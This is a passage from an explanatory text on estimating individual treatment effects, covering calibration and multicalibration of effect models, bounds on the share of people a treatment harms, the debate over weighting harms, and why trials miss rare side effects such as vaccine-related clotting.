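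*Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* (Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) raises the more serious objection that the best possible model can score worse than guessing. In the paper's hypothetical example, half of the patients considering breast cancer surgery have low-grade tumours and half have high-grade ones.

| Tumour grade | Harmed | No difference | Helped | Average benefit |
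|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 1% | 74% | +49 points |
| High | 14% | 18% | 68% | +54 points |

A perfect model would rank patients with high-grade tumours first, because they gain more on average. But if we compare a random patient from each row, the low-grade patient does better 24% of the time and the high-grade patient 22%, so the perfect model scores 0.491. The statistic depends only on which patient did better, not by how much, so it gives too little weight to the harm common among low-grade patients.

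Such failures were usually small in Xia and colleagues' search, with a median score of 0.492 and a minimum of 0.419. But real models often score only slightly above 0.5, so even small distortions matter. The score also depends on whether patients are matched by their characteristics or by their predicted benefit. This choice usually changed the score by less than 0.05, but in one case by 0.25. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* argues that it isn't clear what the statistic is meant to estimate. The true score also depends on how each person's two potential outcomes are related, which can't be learned from a standard trial. Comparing actual effects across bands, with their confidence intervals, is easier to defend.

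### Calibrated overall, wrong for everyone

Suppose a model predicts that the invented drug will raise every patient's chance of recovery by 10 points. All 1,000 patients have the same prediction, and the drug's average effect on them is 10 points, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But its prediction is 10 points too low for group A, where the effect is +20 points, and 30 points too high for group B, where it is −20 points.

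van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects*, explain this by splitting a model's mean squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = calibration error + distortion.

Distortion is the variance of the true CATE among people who get the same prediction. For the +10 model, the distortion is 0.75 × 10² + 0.25 × 30² = 300, so the typical error is about 17 points (the square root of 300). A calibration check can't detect this error because the model's calibration error is zero.

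Overall calibration still gives some protection. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that following a perfectly calibrated model's recommendations is at least as good as the best single policy for everybody. Here the model recommends treating everyone, which is better than treating nobody but worse than treating only group A.

### Causal isotonic calibration

Van der Laan and colleagues' main contribution is a way to repair a badly calibrated model. It relies on an earlier finding that effect models often get the size of effects wrong while still ranking groups correctly. The method keeps the ranking and replaces the numbers:

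1. Calculate a doubly robust score for each person in data that the model has not used.
2. Sort these people by predicted effect.
3. Find the staircase that fits the scores best without ever stepping down.
4. Replace each prediction with the height of its step.

The table shows the idea with four equal bands of patients, though the real method chooses the steps from individual scores.

| Original prediction | Average score | Repaired prediction |
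|---|---|---|
| +5 | +8 | +6 |
| +15 | +4 | +6 |
| +25 | +14 | +13 |
| +35 | +12 | +13 |

The first two scores are in the wrong order, so the method merges those bands and gives both the average. It does the same with the last two. The original model predicted a spread of 30 points between the top and bottom bands, but the data support a spread of about 7.

If researchers know the treatment probabilities, as in a trial, the squared calibration error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of people used for the repair. Using eight times as many people would halve the typical error. This rate holds no matter how poor the original model was. A variant called cross-calibration alternates which parts of the data are used for fitting and which for repair, so that everyone contributes to both.

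In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 people, the repair substantially reduced the calibration error of random forests and boosted trees and made their effect estimates more accurate. It had little effect on models that were already well calibrated.

The method can't recover differences that the original model missed. A model that predicts +10 for everyone still predicts +10 for everyone after calibration. If a model wrongly predicts +5 for group A and +15 for group B, the best-fitting step function that never decreases merges the two groups and also predicts +10 for everyone.

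### Calibration within groups

Predicted effects should be checked separately in each group that matters. A model is calibrated within a group if the average effect among members with the same prediction equals that prediction. Multicalibration requires this, within some tolerance, for every group on a list. The groups may overlap, as do women, people over 65 and women over 65.

Multi-accuracy is a weaker standard than multicalibration. It requires only that the average error in each group be close to zero. Suppose group A has equal numbers of men and women, and a model predicts +30 for the men and +10 for the women when the true effect is +20 for both. The errors cancel, so the model is multi-accurate for groups A and B. It isn't multicalibrated, because the people with a prediction of +30 gain only 20. Adding men and women to the list of groups would reveal the error under either standard.

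The usual correction algorithm is a loop:

1. Using fresh data, find the group whose predictions have the largest systematic error.
2. Shift the predictions for that group to remove some or all of the error.
3. Check every group again, and stop when no error exceeds the tolerance.

For the +10 model, the loop would lower group B's predictions by 30 points and raise group A's by 10.

The loop takes more rounds when groups overlap. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients are older, 300 of them in group A and 200 in group B, so that their average effect is +4. The loop might first lower all older patients' predictions from +10 to +4, which is correct on average. Group B's average prediction is then +5.2, so the loop lowers it by 25.2 points to −20. This lowers the average prediction for older patients to about −6, so the loop has to correct them again. The loop eventually finishes because each full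 correction reduces the mean squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of its average error, and the mean squared error can't fall below zero.

#### Data and small groups

The loop needs data that the original model didn't use, with treated and untreated people in every group. With 100 patients from group B, half of them treated, the standard error of the group's estimated effect is about 10 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,300 patients. When the loop searches many small groups for the worst one, the largest apparent error may be due to chance, as in the previous section. Correcting a chance error would make the predictions worse.

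Many definitions of multicalibration also allow large errors in small groups, because they multiply a group's error by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 2 points, predictions for a group that makes up 5% of patients could be wrong by 40 points and still pass. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst group's error after dividing by the group's size. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) instead weights each group by its signal-to-noise ratio, which prioritizes large groups until their errors are fixed. This avoids correcting for noise, but may delay corrections for a small group at risk of serious harm. A developer who reports that a model is multicalibrated should say which groups were included, how many people each contained and which measure was used.

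Multicalibration remains uncommon in industry even for ordinary predictions. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, attribute this to three problems with existing methods: users must list the groups by hand, the methods don't scale to very large datasets, and they can make a model worse in other ways.

### Predictions for a new population

Correcting the predictions for each group also helps when another hospital uses the model. If the mix of patients there is different, the +10 model's average prediction will be wrong, while a model that is right on average within both groups will still give the correct overall average.

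*Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) develops this idea for cases where nobody knows in advance how the new population will differ. Its simplest method starts with a T-learner and corrects the two models separately, one against treated people's outcomes and the other against untreated people's. Because these outcomes are recorded, the correction doesn't require knowing anyone's individual effect. The method fits a regression to the remaining errors to find the kinds of people with the largest errors, rather than checking a list of groups. When there is little data, it avoids fitting noise by taking small steps and stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

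The corrected T-learner consistently beat the original in simulations when the new population differed moderately or strongly from the old one. It could also beat a causal forest when training samples were small. The advantage shrank as the training data grew.

Kern and colleagues also used data on hormone therapy and blood pressure from the Women's Health Initiative, which included a large observational study and a randomised trial. They fitted models to the observational data, which probably had unmeasured confounding, and corrected them with small samples from the trial. The correction reduced the bias, and the corrected models estimated individual CATEs more accurately than a causal forest fitted only to a small trial sample. However, the "true" CATEs in this comparison were estimated from another part of the trial, and the main analysis used only age and ethnicity to predict effects.

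The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of patients along the characteristics that the correction examined. If the drug works differently in group B at the new hospital, perhaps because patients there take another medicine alongside it, the old corrections will be wrong.

### Averaging individual predictions by group

Organisations often report an effect for a country or an age group by averaging a model's predictions for the people in it. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, warn that this average may not equal the group's actual average effect, even if the model was trained on a randomised experiment. Most models minimise error over the whole population, so their errors may cancel out overall but not within a group. Regularisation adds to the problem by pulling predictions for small groups towards the overall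 average.

A model may also lack data on the relevant characteristic. If its inputs don't identify who belongs to group B, it will correctly predict +10 for a random patient, but its predictions for group B will average +10 instead of −20.

Averaging ratios causes a separate problem, because the result can differ from the ratio for the whole group. Suppose a treatment raises recovery from 10% to 20% in half of a group and leaves it at 50% in the other half. The two ratios, 2 and 1, average 1.5, but recovery in the whole group rises from 30% to 35%, a ratio of 1.17. Weighting each half's ratio by its recovery rate without treatment gives the correct ratio. The unweighted average can also be too low, although Persson and colleagues write that it can only be too high. If recovery stays at 10% in one half and rises from 40% to 80% in the other, the unweighted average is again 1.5, but the true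 ratio is 1.8.

Their test for group bias subtracts the effect measured in an experiment from the model's average prediction for the same group. Subtracting this estimated bias from every prediction seems the natural repair, but in a small group the estimate may be mostly noise. They recommend subtracting only a fraction of it, which has the same form as the shrinkage weight described earlier:

b² / (b² + s²),

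where b is the group's true bias, which has to be estimated, and s is the standard error of the estimate. Noisier estimates therefore lead to smaller corrections.

Persson and colleagues applied this to an experiment on the travel website Booking.com, with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. The treatment was a free benefit meant to encourage hotel bookings. The company's model used eight measures of users' behaviour but not their country, and its predictions varied much less between countries than the measured effects did. In the least represented countries, the estimated bias ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the measured country effects. In the five largest countries, it stayed within ±1 standard deviation. Some of the spread among small countries must be noise in the experiment's estimates.

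Subtracting the full bias reduced the largest overestimate to just above 1 standard deviation but increased the largest underestimate by nearly 1. Subtracting a fraction of the bias avoided that increase and brought the predictions closest to the effects measured in separate data.

The repair shifts everyone in a country by the same amount, so it can correct the country's average without improving the predictions for individuals. Persson and colleagues show that it can reduce profits when a company uses the corrected predictions to choose who gets an offer. Patients could similarly end up worse off if an advisor corrected a group's average and then used the shifted predictions to decide whom to treat.

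### Intervals that fail a group

Some advisors give a range instead of a single number. A common method, conformal prediction, measures a model's errors on people who were not in its training data and makes the range wide enough to cover, say, 90% of their outcomes. If new patients resemble those people, about 90% of the new patients' outcomes will fall inside their ranges.

That promise covers patients as a whole. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will take to recover, and recovery times vary much more in group B. A range of the same width for everyone might cover 97% of group A and only 69% of group B. Overall coverage is then

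0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 69% = 90%.

The stated figure is correct overall, but nearly a third of the people in group B fall outside their ranges. Bi and colleagues also distinguish guarantees for a population average from statements about particular groups or individuals.

Developers can set the width of the range separately for each group, but this again requires enough data from each group. With 20 people from a group, a 90% range depends almost entirely on the two largest errors. A patient who belongs to several groups may also need a different width for each. Ranges for treatment effects are even harder to check, because nobody can observe a person's own effect.

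### What a correct group estimate leaves open

Every patient belongs to many groups, and the correct average effect may differ from group to group. The drug's average effect is +4 among older patients and −20 in group B. An advisor who quoted +4 to an older patient in group B would be giving bad advice, even though that estimate is perfectly calibrated for older patients as a whole. The −20 estimate is better because, in this example, age makes no difference once the group is known. With real data, an advisor often has to choose between a precise estimate for a broad group and an uncertain one for a narrow group.

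Even a perfect estimate for the narrowest group is an average, so it can't show whether the drug would help or harm a particular patient in group B.

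## People harmed inside a group that benefits on average

The invented drug helps group A on average, but some patients there might recover without it and fail to recover with it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of such people the fraction negatively affected (FNA). If Y = 1 means recovery,

FNA = P(Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0).

Kallus gives the example of a company testing a new version of its website. Half of the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one, so the average effect is zero. The change may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have stopped every user who would have clicked on the old version from clicking and led everyone else to click. In the second case, half of all users responded worse to the new version.

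### Why a perfect trial cannot measure it

The fraction negatively affected (FNA) depends on what would happen to each person both with and without the treatment, but a trial records only one of these outcomes per person. Kallus proves that even unlimited data can't determine the FNA, except in the unusual case where, for every kind of patient that researchers can distinguish, the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. For example, if nobody survives a disease untreated, a drug can't kill anyone who would have lived, so the FNA is zero.

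Data can still bound the FNA. In a group of patients with the same measured characteristics, let μ₀ be the share who would recover untreated and μ₁ the share who would recover treated. Anyone the treatment harms would recover without it but not with it. The share harmed therefore can't exceed the smaller of μ₀ and 1 − μ₁.

For the lower bound, note that the share harmed minus the share helped equals μ₀ − μ₁. The share helped can't be negative, so the share harmed is at least μ₀ − μ₁ when that difference is positive. Otherwise it may be zero. Averaging over all groups gives Kallus's bounds:

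lower bound = E[max(μ₀(X) − μ₁(X), 0)]

upper bound = E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))].

The lower bound is the average of the negative part of the CATE, with its sign reversed. These are the tightest possible bounds, because any value between them is consistent with the data. The table shows both bounds for the invented drug.

| Patients | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Lowest share harmed | Highest share harmed |
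|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, groups unknown | 50% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Group A | 50% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Group B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone, groups known | 50% | 60% | 5% | 35% |

The last row weights the two groups by size, so the upper bound is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 35%. The drug harms between 50 and 350 of the 1,000 patients. Characteristics that predict outcomes better would narrow this range. In a simulation by Kallus, the range shrank from 0–50% to almost exactly 25% as the characteristics became more predictive.

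The lower bound is zero for group A, as it is for any group with a positive average effect. Trial data alone can't prove that a treatment harms anyone in such a group unless researchers can divide the group further. Treating only group A might harm nobody or 225 people.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, consider the case in which outcomes with and without treatment are unrelated among people with the same characteristics. The share harmed is then μ₀ × (1 − μ₁), which is 15% in group A, 35% in group B and 20% overall. Often, a more realistic assumption is that patients who would do well without a drug also tend to do well with it, because they are healthier. The overall share harmed is then at most 20%. An ordinary trial can't test this assumption, and it could be wrong for a drug that helps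 very sick patients but is dangerous for those with a mild illness.

### Job counselling in France

Kallus applied the bounds to a large experiment with unemployed people in France that compared standard benefits, counselling by a public provider and counselling by a private one. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months.

Replacing private counselling with public counselling has a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might do it, especially if it also saved money. Without information about individuals, the lower bound on the share of people harmed is zero. When Kallus added characteristics recorded before the programme, the lower bound rose above zero, and so did the lower end of its confidence interval. Some people would therefore have found work within six months with private counselling but not with public counselling. Kallus found the same for replacing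 standard benefits with either kind of counselling.

The method shows harm by finding kinds of people for whom the change lowers employment on average. Chance differences can be mistaken for real ones, but Kallus reduces this risk with cross-fitting. If the model wrongly includes people who benefit, their gains offset some of the losses and make the estimated lower bound on harm too low. In a randomised experiment, a poor model is therefore more likely to cause real harm to be missed than to produce a false finding of harm.

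The characteristics were only somewhat informative and the lower bound was just above zero, so the result is consistent with the change harming very few people or a great many. It doesn't identify who would be harmed. Kallus suggests starting by describing the people whose predicted effect is negative.

### What the spread of outcomes reveals

Bounds based on the CATE are of little use if researchers haven't measured the characteristics that influence the effect. The partial test described earlier, which compares how much outcomes vary in the two arms, can still help. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (Boileau, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal version that estimates the standard deviation of outcomes with and without treatment, using patients' characteristics to make the estimates more precise. This version can detect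 variation in the effect even if no measured characteristic explains it.

In one simulation, a treatment raised a score by 2 points for half of patients and lowered it by 2 for the rest, so the average effect was zero. The standard deviation of scores was 2 points without treatment and about 2.8 with it. When nothing in the data helped predict which half a patient was in, a causal forest almost never detected the variation in effects. Most versions of the new test detected it more than 80% of the time with only 250 patients. This was a fairly easy case, because the effects varied as much as the untreated scores did.

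Unequal standard deviations don't show that the treatment made anyone worse off. The simulation would have produced the same standard deviations if the treatment had added 4 points for half of patients and nothing for the others.

Equal spread in the two arms doesn't show that the effect is constant. Suppose half of patients would score 2 without a drug and half would score 8, and the drug turns every 2 into an 8 and every 8 into a 2. Both arms would have the same mix of scores, although the drug makes half of patients much worse. Boileau and colleagues expect such exact cancellation to be uncommon.

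Comparing variances adds no information when the outcome is yes or no. If a share p of patients recover, the variance is p(1 − p), so the recovery rate already determines it.

Boileau and colleagues applied their test to two trials of temperature control after cardiac arrest, neither of which had found a significant difference in average survival. In the larger trial, with 1,900 patients, the standard deviations of survival time over six months differed by 0.87 days (95% interval 0.22 to 1.51). In the smaller, with 950 patients, they differed by 3.9 days (interval −10.0 to 17.8). The smaller number of patients, which Boileau and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation, can't fully explain the wider interval. The smaller trial's standard error was 21 times as large, and halving a sample normally makes the standard error only about 1.4 times as large.

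They conclude that effects vary in the larger trial, but probably not in a way that should change treatment. The small difference in spread only weakly supports the second part, because it implies that the standard deviation of the individual effects is at least 0.87 days but allows it to be far larger. Stronger support comes from a separate analysis that looked for patient characteristics that change the effect and found none.

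### Treatment rules that limit harm

Most methods for choosing whom to treat recommend treatment whenever the CATE is positive. Wu and colleagues instead look for the rule that produces the most good outcomes while harming no more than a fixed share of the population, such as 5%. If the cap matters, the best rule is to treat people with characteristics x only when

share helped(x) > (1 + β) × share harmed(x).

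A stricter cap means a higher β. With a β of 1, for example, a group gets the treatment only if it helps more than twice as many people as it harms.

Since the share harmed can't be determined from the data, Wu and colleagues propose several substitutes. The most cautious is Kallus's upper bound, which for the invented drug means assuming that treatment harms 30% of group A. A hospital that wanted to harm at most 50 of its 1,000 patients could then treat only 167 people from group A, perhaps chosen by lottery, and would gain 33 recoveries instead of 150. If it assumed that each person's outcomes with and without the drug were unrelated, it could treat 333 people and gain 67 recoveries.

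The simulations of Wu and colleagues show a similar trade-off. Treating everyone with a positive estimated CATE harmed about 15% of people, and 56% had a good outcome. Rules with a 5% cap on harm reduced the share harmed to about 5% and the share with a good outcome to about 52%. Wu and colleagues call this drop in good outcomes a minor loss. Per 1,000 people, the cap prevented 100 harms but withheld treatment from about 140 people whom the treatment would have helped.

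They also applied the rules to records of 5,735 critically ill patients. Doctors had given 38% of them right heart catheterisation, which involves threading a tube into the heart to take measurements. Treating by the sign of the CATE would have given the procedure to 75% of patients. The most cautious rule with a 5% cap would have given it to about the same share as doctors did, but to different patients, with higher predicted survival.

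This is weak evidence that the rules would save lives, because the same fitted models were used to select the patients and to predict their survival, and doctors had not assigned the procedure at random. An earlier study of these patients raised concerns that the procedure might harm many of them, which is hard to reconcile with recommending it for three-quarters of them.

### Two drugs with the same trial results

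A harm cap sacrifices recoveries to reduce a number that nobody can observe. Researchers disagree about whether that number should affect decisions at all.

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that treatment decisions should take into account the people a treatment harms, not only its average effect. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Two very different drugs could produce this result.

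| Out of 1,000 patients | Harmless drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 900 | 800 |
| Die either way | 100 | 0 |
| Saved by the drug | 0 | 100 |
| Killed by the drug | 0 | 100 |
| Total deaths without the drug | 100 | 100 |
| Total deaths with the drug | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the drug also relieves pain for a while. Mueller and Pearl think everyone would accept the harmless drug. The risky drug would frighten away people with mild pain but might attract people in unbearable pain, who would risk death for a 10% chance of being saved. This assumes that patients should care about the drug's effect on them personally, not only about its average effect on similar people.

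The example is less persuasive than it first appears. A patient who can't tell which row of the table they belong to has a 10% chance of dying whether they take the risky drug, the harmless drug or neither, and both drugs relieve pain. Someone who accepts only the harmless drug must therefore object to something besides the chance of dying, such as being killed by a pill they chose to take.

#### Counting harm more heavily

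Some researchers think this objection deserves weight. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang propose that harming someone with a treatment should count as worse than failing to treat someone it would have saved. Sarvet and Stensrud explain in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023) that the proposal is meant to express the medical principle "first, do no harm". According to Dawid and Senn in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Richens, Beard and Thompson also judge a decision partly by what would have happened otherwise in *Counterfactual harm* (2022).

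Suppose a doctor considers a death caused by treatment 1.5 times as bad as a death that treatment could have prevented. Per 1,000 patients, the risky drug then scores 100 − 150 = −50 and the harmless drug scores zero. The doctor might prescribe the harmless drug and refuse to prescribe the risky one, although trials of the two drugs would give identical results. If both kinds of death counted equally, each drug would score zero because the score would depend only on the average effect, and the doctor would not need to know the FNA.

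Preferences of this kind aren't necessarily irrational. Economists have studied people who care about how a choice compares with the alternative they gave up, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) cites the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. But people who regret a bet or an investment usually learn what they missed. When a patient dies after taking the risky drug, the doctor never learns whether the patient would have lived without it.

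#### The case against

Dawid and Senn argue that a decision should depend only on the outcomes each option is likely to produce, given what the doctor knows at the time. The doctor should therefore treat whenever the CATE is positive. Any rule that uses the same information but gives a different answer leads to fewer recoveries. They find that loss hard to defend ethically and call the alternative to their approach "dangerously misguided". By their reasoning, the harmless drug and the risky drug are equally good, and doctors should offer both for pain.

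They also doubt that potential outcomes exist before treatment, because whether a patient survives may depend on chance events that happen later. If so, there may be no fact about whether a particular patient who died on the drug would have lived without it, and the rows for people saved and killed would not describe real groups.

Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they raise similar concerns. A health service that counts harms more heavily will generally allow more deaths than one that minimises deaths. It also can't use its records to check whether it has prevented the harms it cares about. Defenders can answer that they accept the extra deaths because they don't regard all deaths as equally bad, but that doesn't solve the problem of checking results.

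A further difficulty is that the data may not tell a harm-averse doctor what to do. Suppose a doctor counts each harm from the invented drug as twice as important as each benefit. If the drug harms h% of group A, it helps (h + 20)%, so its score is

(h + 20) − 2h = 20 − h.

Since h can be anything from 0 to 30, the score can range from −10 to 20. As Sarvet and Stensrud describe it, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Wrongly treating loses at most 10 points and wrongly withholding loses at most 20, so under this rule the doctor should treat. Another standard rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Treating could score −10 and withholding always scores zero, so under that rule the doctor should withhold the drug. A larger trial would not settle which of the two rules is right.

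Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether "do no harm" means what Ben-Michael and colleagues take it to mean. Doctors can properly use a new treatment that trials found no worse on average than the old one, even though it might harm some people whom the old one would have helped. Medical practice therefore allows such harm, but perhaps only because trials can't detect it.

Counting harms more heavily than benefits also requires a default to measure them against. If the risky drug were already standard care, withdrawing it would save 100 people and kill 100 others. A harm-averse doctor would have a reason to keep prescribing a drug they would have refused to introduce. When an advisor compares two established drugs, it may be unclear which one is the default.

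### Learning from what patients choose

Mueller and Pearl also make an argument about evidence rather than values. In their invented example, a trial finds that a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% in both women and men. Researchers then survey patients who are free to choose whether to take it. The table combines the two studies.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive if everyone takes the drug | 49% | 49% |
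| Survive if nobody takes it | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug when free to do so | 70% | 70% |
| Survive when free to choose | 40% | 70% |
| Saved by the drug | 28% | 49% |
| Killed by the drug | 0% | 21% |

The survey reveals a danger to men that the trial could not. When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but only 49% would survive if all of them took the drug. Making everyone take it changes the treatment only of men who would have avoided it, so the drug must kill at least 21% of men. The upper bound here is also 21%, which makes the figure exact, but surveys usually narrow the range without reducing it to a single number.

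Dawid and Senn use the same numbers to show how giving extra weight to harms can lower survival. A doctor who counts each harm three times would compare 49 with 3 × 21 = 63 and refuse to treat any men, so 21% of them would survive instead of 49%.

Mueller and Pearl later defended their approach in a commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's article, comparing counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help mathematicians solve problems about real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that an ordinary analysis finds the same danger if it takes patients' preferences into account. In the example, 70% of men survive if they do what they would choose, whether that is taking the drug or avoiding it, and all of them die if they do the opposite. The drug's average effect on survival is therefore −70 percentage points among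 men who would avoid it and +70 among men who would choose it. Doctors should ask men what they would choose and follow their answer.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. Under Mueller and Pearl's assumptions, the combined data prove that a treatment harms someone exactly when its average effect is harmful among either choosers or avoiders. This answers the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect such harm. It doesn't settle how much weight harm should get, because a harm-averse doctor may also withhold a treatment when the data leave harm possible but unproven.

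*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives a less extreme example. Mr B has survived an illness without taking a certain painkiller and now wants to try it, because only 2 of 1,000 users (0.2%) in an observational study died. But in a randomised trial, 1.6% of people given the drug died. People who choose the drug seem to tolerate it better than those who avoid it, and Mr B has avoided it. His risk could be as high as 3.1%, about 15 times his estimate.

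Combining studies in this way works only if the people in them are alike, including in what they would choose. Dawid and Senn consider this implausible. They cite the TARGET trial of arthritis drugs, which had two parts with nearly identical designs. Patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the start, and even those who took the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different outcomes. People in a trial would probably differ even more from those in a survey of ordinary patients.

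### What better information could gain

The FNA may also matter to someone who counts every recovery equally. The harmless drug and the risky drug look the same in a trial, but only the risky one gives researchers a reason to look for a test that predicts who will benefit, because the harmless one saves no one. A perfect test would let doctors give the risky drug to the 100 people it saves and withhold it from the 100 it kills, reducing deaths from 100 to zero.

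Kallus's bounds also limit how much such a test could achieve. Treating only group A with the invented drug produces 650 recoveries, the most possible with current information. But this could harm up to 225 people in group A and leave up to 75 people in group B without a drug that would have helped them. A perfect test could therefore add from zero to 300 recoveries. The gain would be small if response varies by occasion rather than by patient, as in one reading of Senn's headache example.

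## Rare and severe harms

The fraction negatively affected (FNA) counts every harm equally. A drug that delays recovery by a day in one patient in 1,000 has the same FNA as a drug that kills one in 1,000. So an advisor also needs to know how bad the harms are, and the worst ones are often too rare for a trial to detect.

### Three kinds of tail harm

"Tail harm" can refer to a bad outcome among treated people, worse outcomes at the low end of the range, or a large negative effect on an individual. A treatment can show tail harm in one sense but not another, as it does for four imaginary patients with health scores from 0 to 100.

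| Patient | Score untreated | Score treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Second | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Third | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Fourth | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| Average | 50 | 55 | +5 |

The lowest score among treated patients is 30. This score alone is not evidence that the treatment caused harm, because patients can do badly for other reasons. In ISIS-2, for example, many patients on aspirin died, although aspirin reduced deaths.

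To find out whether the low end got worse, researchers put each set of scores in order and compare them. Without treatment the scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80. With treatment they are 30, 50, 60 and 80, so the two lowest scores rise by 10 points and the other two stay the same. Wang and colleagues define this comparison as the quantile treatment effect,

Q₁(τ) − Q₀(τ),

where Q₁(τ) is the score that separates the lowest share τ of treated outcomes from the rest, and Q₀(τ) does the same for untreated outcomes.

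No quantile is lower with treatment, yet the fourth patient loses 50 points. Comparing quantiles misses this loss because the lowest score with treatment is the fourth patient's, while the lowest score without it is the first patient's. Kallus (2022) points out in *Treatment Effect Risk* that comparing the bottom 10% of each arm does not give the effect on any actual 10% of people. It would if treatment left everyone in the same order, but a trial can't show whether that is true.

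The choice of measure can change the decision. A health service that wants fewer people in very poor health would welcome this treatment because it raises the lowest score, but the fourth patient would refuse it.

### The average effect among the worst affected

Kallus measures large negative effects with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which investors use to describe their worst losses. Here it means the average effect among the share α of people with the lowest effects. For the four patients above, the CVaR is −50 points for the worst-affected quarter, −15 for the worst-affected half, and +5 for everyone, which is the average treatment effect (ATE).

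A trial can't measure the CVaR directly, but it can provide an upper bound. By definition, no quarter of the population has a lower average effect than the worst-affected quarter. With the invented drug, group B is a quarter of the population and has an average effect of −20 points, so the worst-affected quarter must average −20 or lower. More generally, researchers can rank people by their CATE and average the CATEs of the lowest-ranked share α, which gives Kallus's upper bound. The CATEs alone provide no lower bound, because the effects on people with the same characteristics may differ by any amount.

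For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, Kallus shows that the CVaR depends only on the FNA and the ATE. It is the largest of

−1, −FNA/α, and 1 + (ATE − 1)/α.

The first term applies when the worst-affected share contains only people the treatment harms. The second applies when it also contains people the treatment doesn't affect, who bring the average closer to zero. The third applies when it extends to people the treatment helps. When α = 1, the third term equals the ATE.

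The invented drug has an ATE of 10 points and harms between 5% and 35% of patients, which gives these ranges in percentage points.

| Worst-affected share | Lowest possible average effect | Highest possible average effect | Upper bound from the CATEs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −100 | −100 | −20 |
| 25% | −100 | −20 | −20 |
| 50% | −70 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The first row is exact. The drug must harm at least 5% of patients, so everyone in the worst-affected 5% would recover without the drug but not with it. The CATE bound is weaker because it doesn't use the fact that each patient either recovers or does not.

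The CVaR is more useful when outcomes vary by degree, such as income or months of survival. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus studied a hypothetical change to job counselling in France and found a small average benefit but a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

Like the lower bound on the FNA, the upper bound on the CVaR can show harm only if some measured characteristic predicts it. If a drug helps most patients a little and kills one in 50,000 at random, the upper bound calculated from the CATEs can be positive no matter how small a share of patients is considered.

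### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose a treatment causes a certain harm in a share p of people. The chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the risk:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of the 100 treated patients in a subgroup has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be almost 3%, or about one in 34. An advisor that told a similar patient "no serious reactions occurred" would be accurate, but the data would not rule out a risk of that size.

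By the rule of three, excluding a risk of one in 50,000 with 95% confidence takes 150,000 treated people without a single case. If the risk is one in 50,000, a trial that treats 10,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case, and researchers could easily dismiss one case as a coincidence.

The 3/n rule suits harms that almost never happen without the treatment. But heart attacks will occur in both arms of a large trial, so researchers have to detect a difference between the two rates. They would need about 163,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, which would mean 1,000 extra heart attacks per million people treated.

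The main trials of Covid-19 vaccines had tens of thousands of participants. *Covid-19 vaccines* (Prieto-Alhambra, Jodicke and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, explains that nobody knew of the vaccines' serious side effects at approval because they were too rare for even a very large trial to detect.

### What surveillance adds and how it misleads

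Once a treatment is widely used, regulators can look for harms among millions of people. In the UK, patients and health workers report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. For Covid-19 vaccines, the MHRA also invited a random sample of vaccinated people to join active follow-up, monitored a list of conditions chosen in advance, and planned formal studies to confirm and measure any suspected effect.

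The reports revealed a dangerous reaction to AstraZeneca's vaccine, in which blood clots, sometimes in the brain, occur with low platelet levels. The table shows how the number of UK cases grew, according to Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues.

| Date | Cases reported | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 3 | – |
| 18 March 2021 | 5 | – |
| 1 April 2021 | 62 | – |
| 7 April 2021 | 79 | About 4 per million doses |
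| 7 May 2021 | 262 | – |
| November 2022 | 445 | 21.8 per million doses under age 50, 11.3 from age 50 |

The February figure came from more than 8 million vaccinated people, which would suggest a risk below one in a million. The later increase does not mean the vaccine became more dangerous, because more people had received it and doctors reported earlier cases once they knew what to look for.

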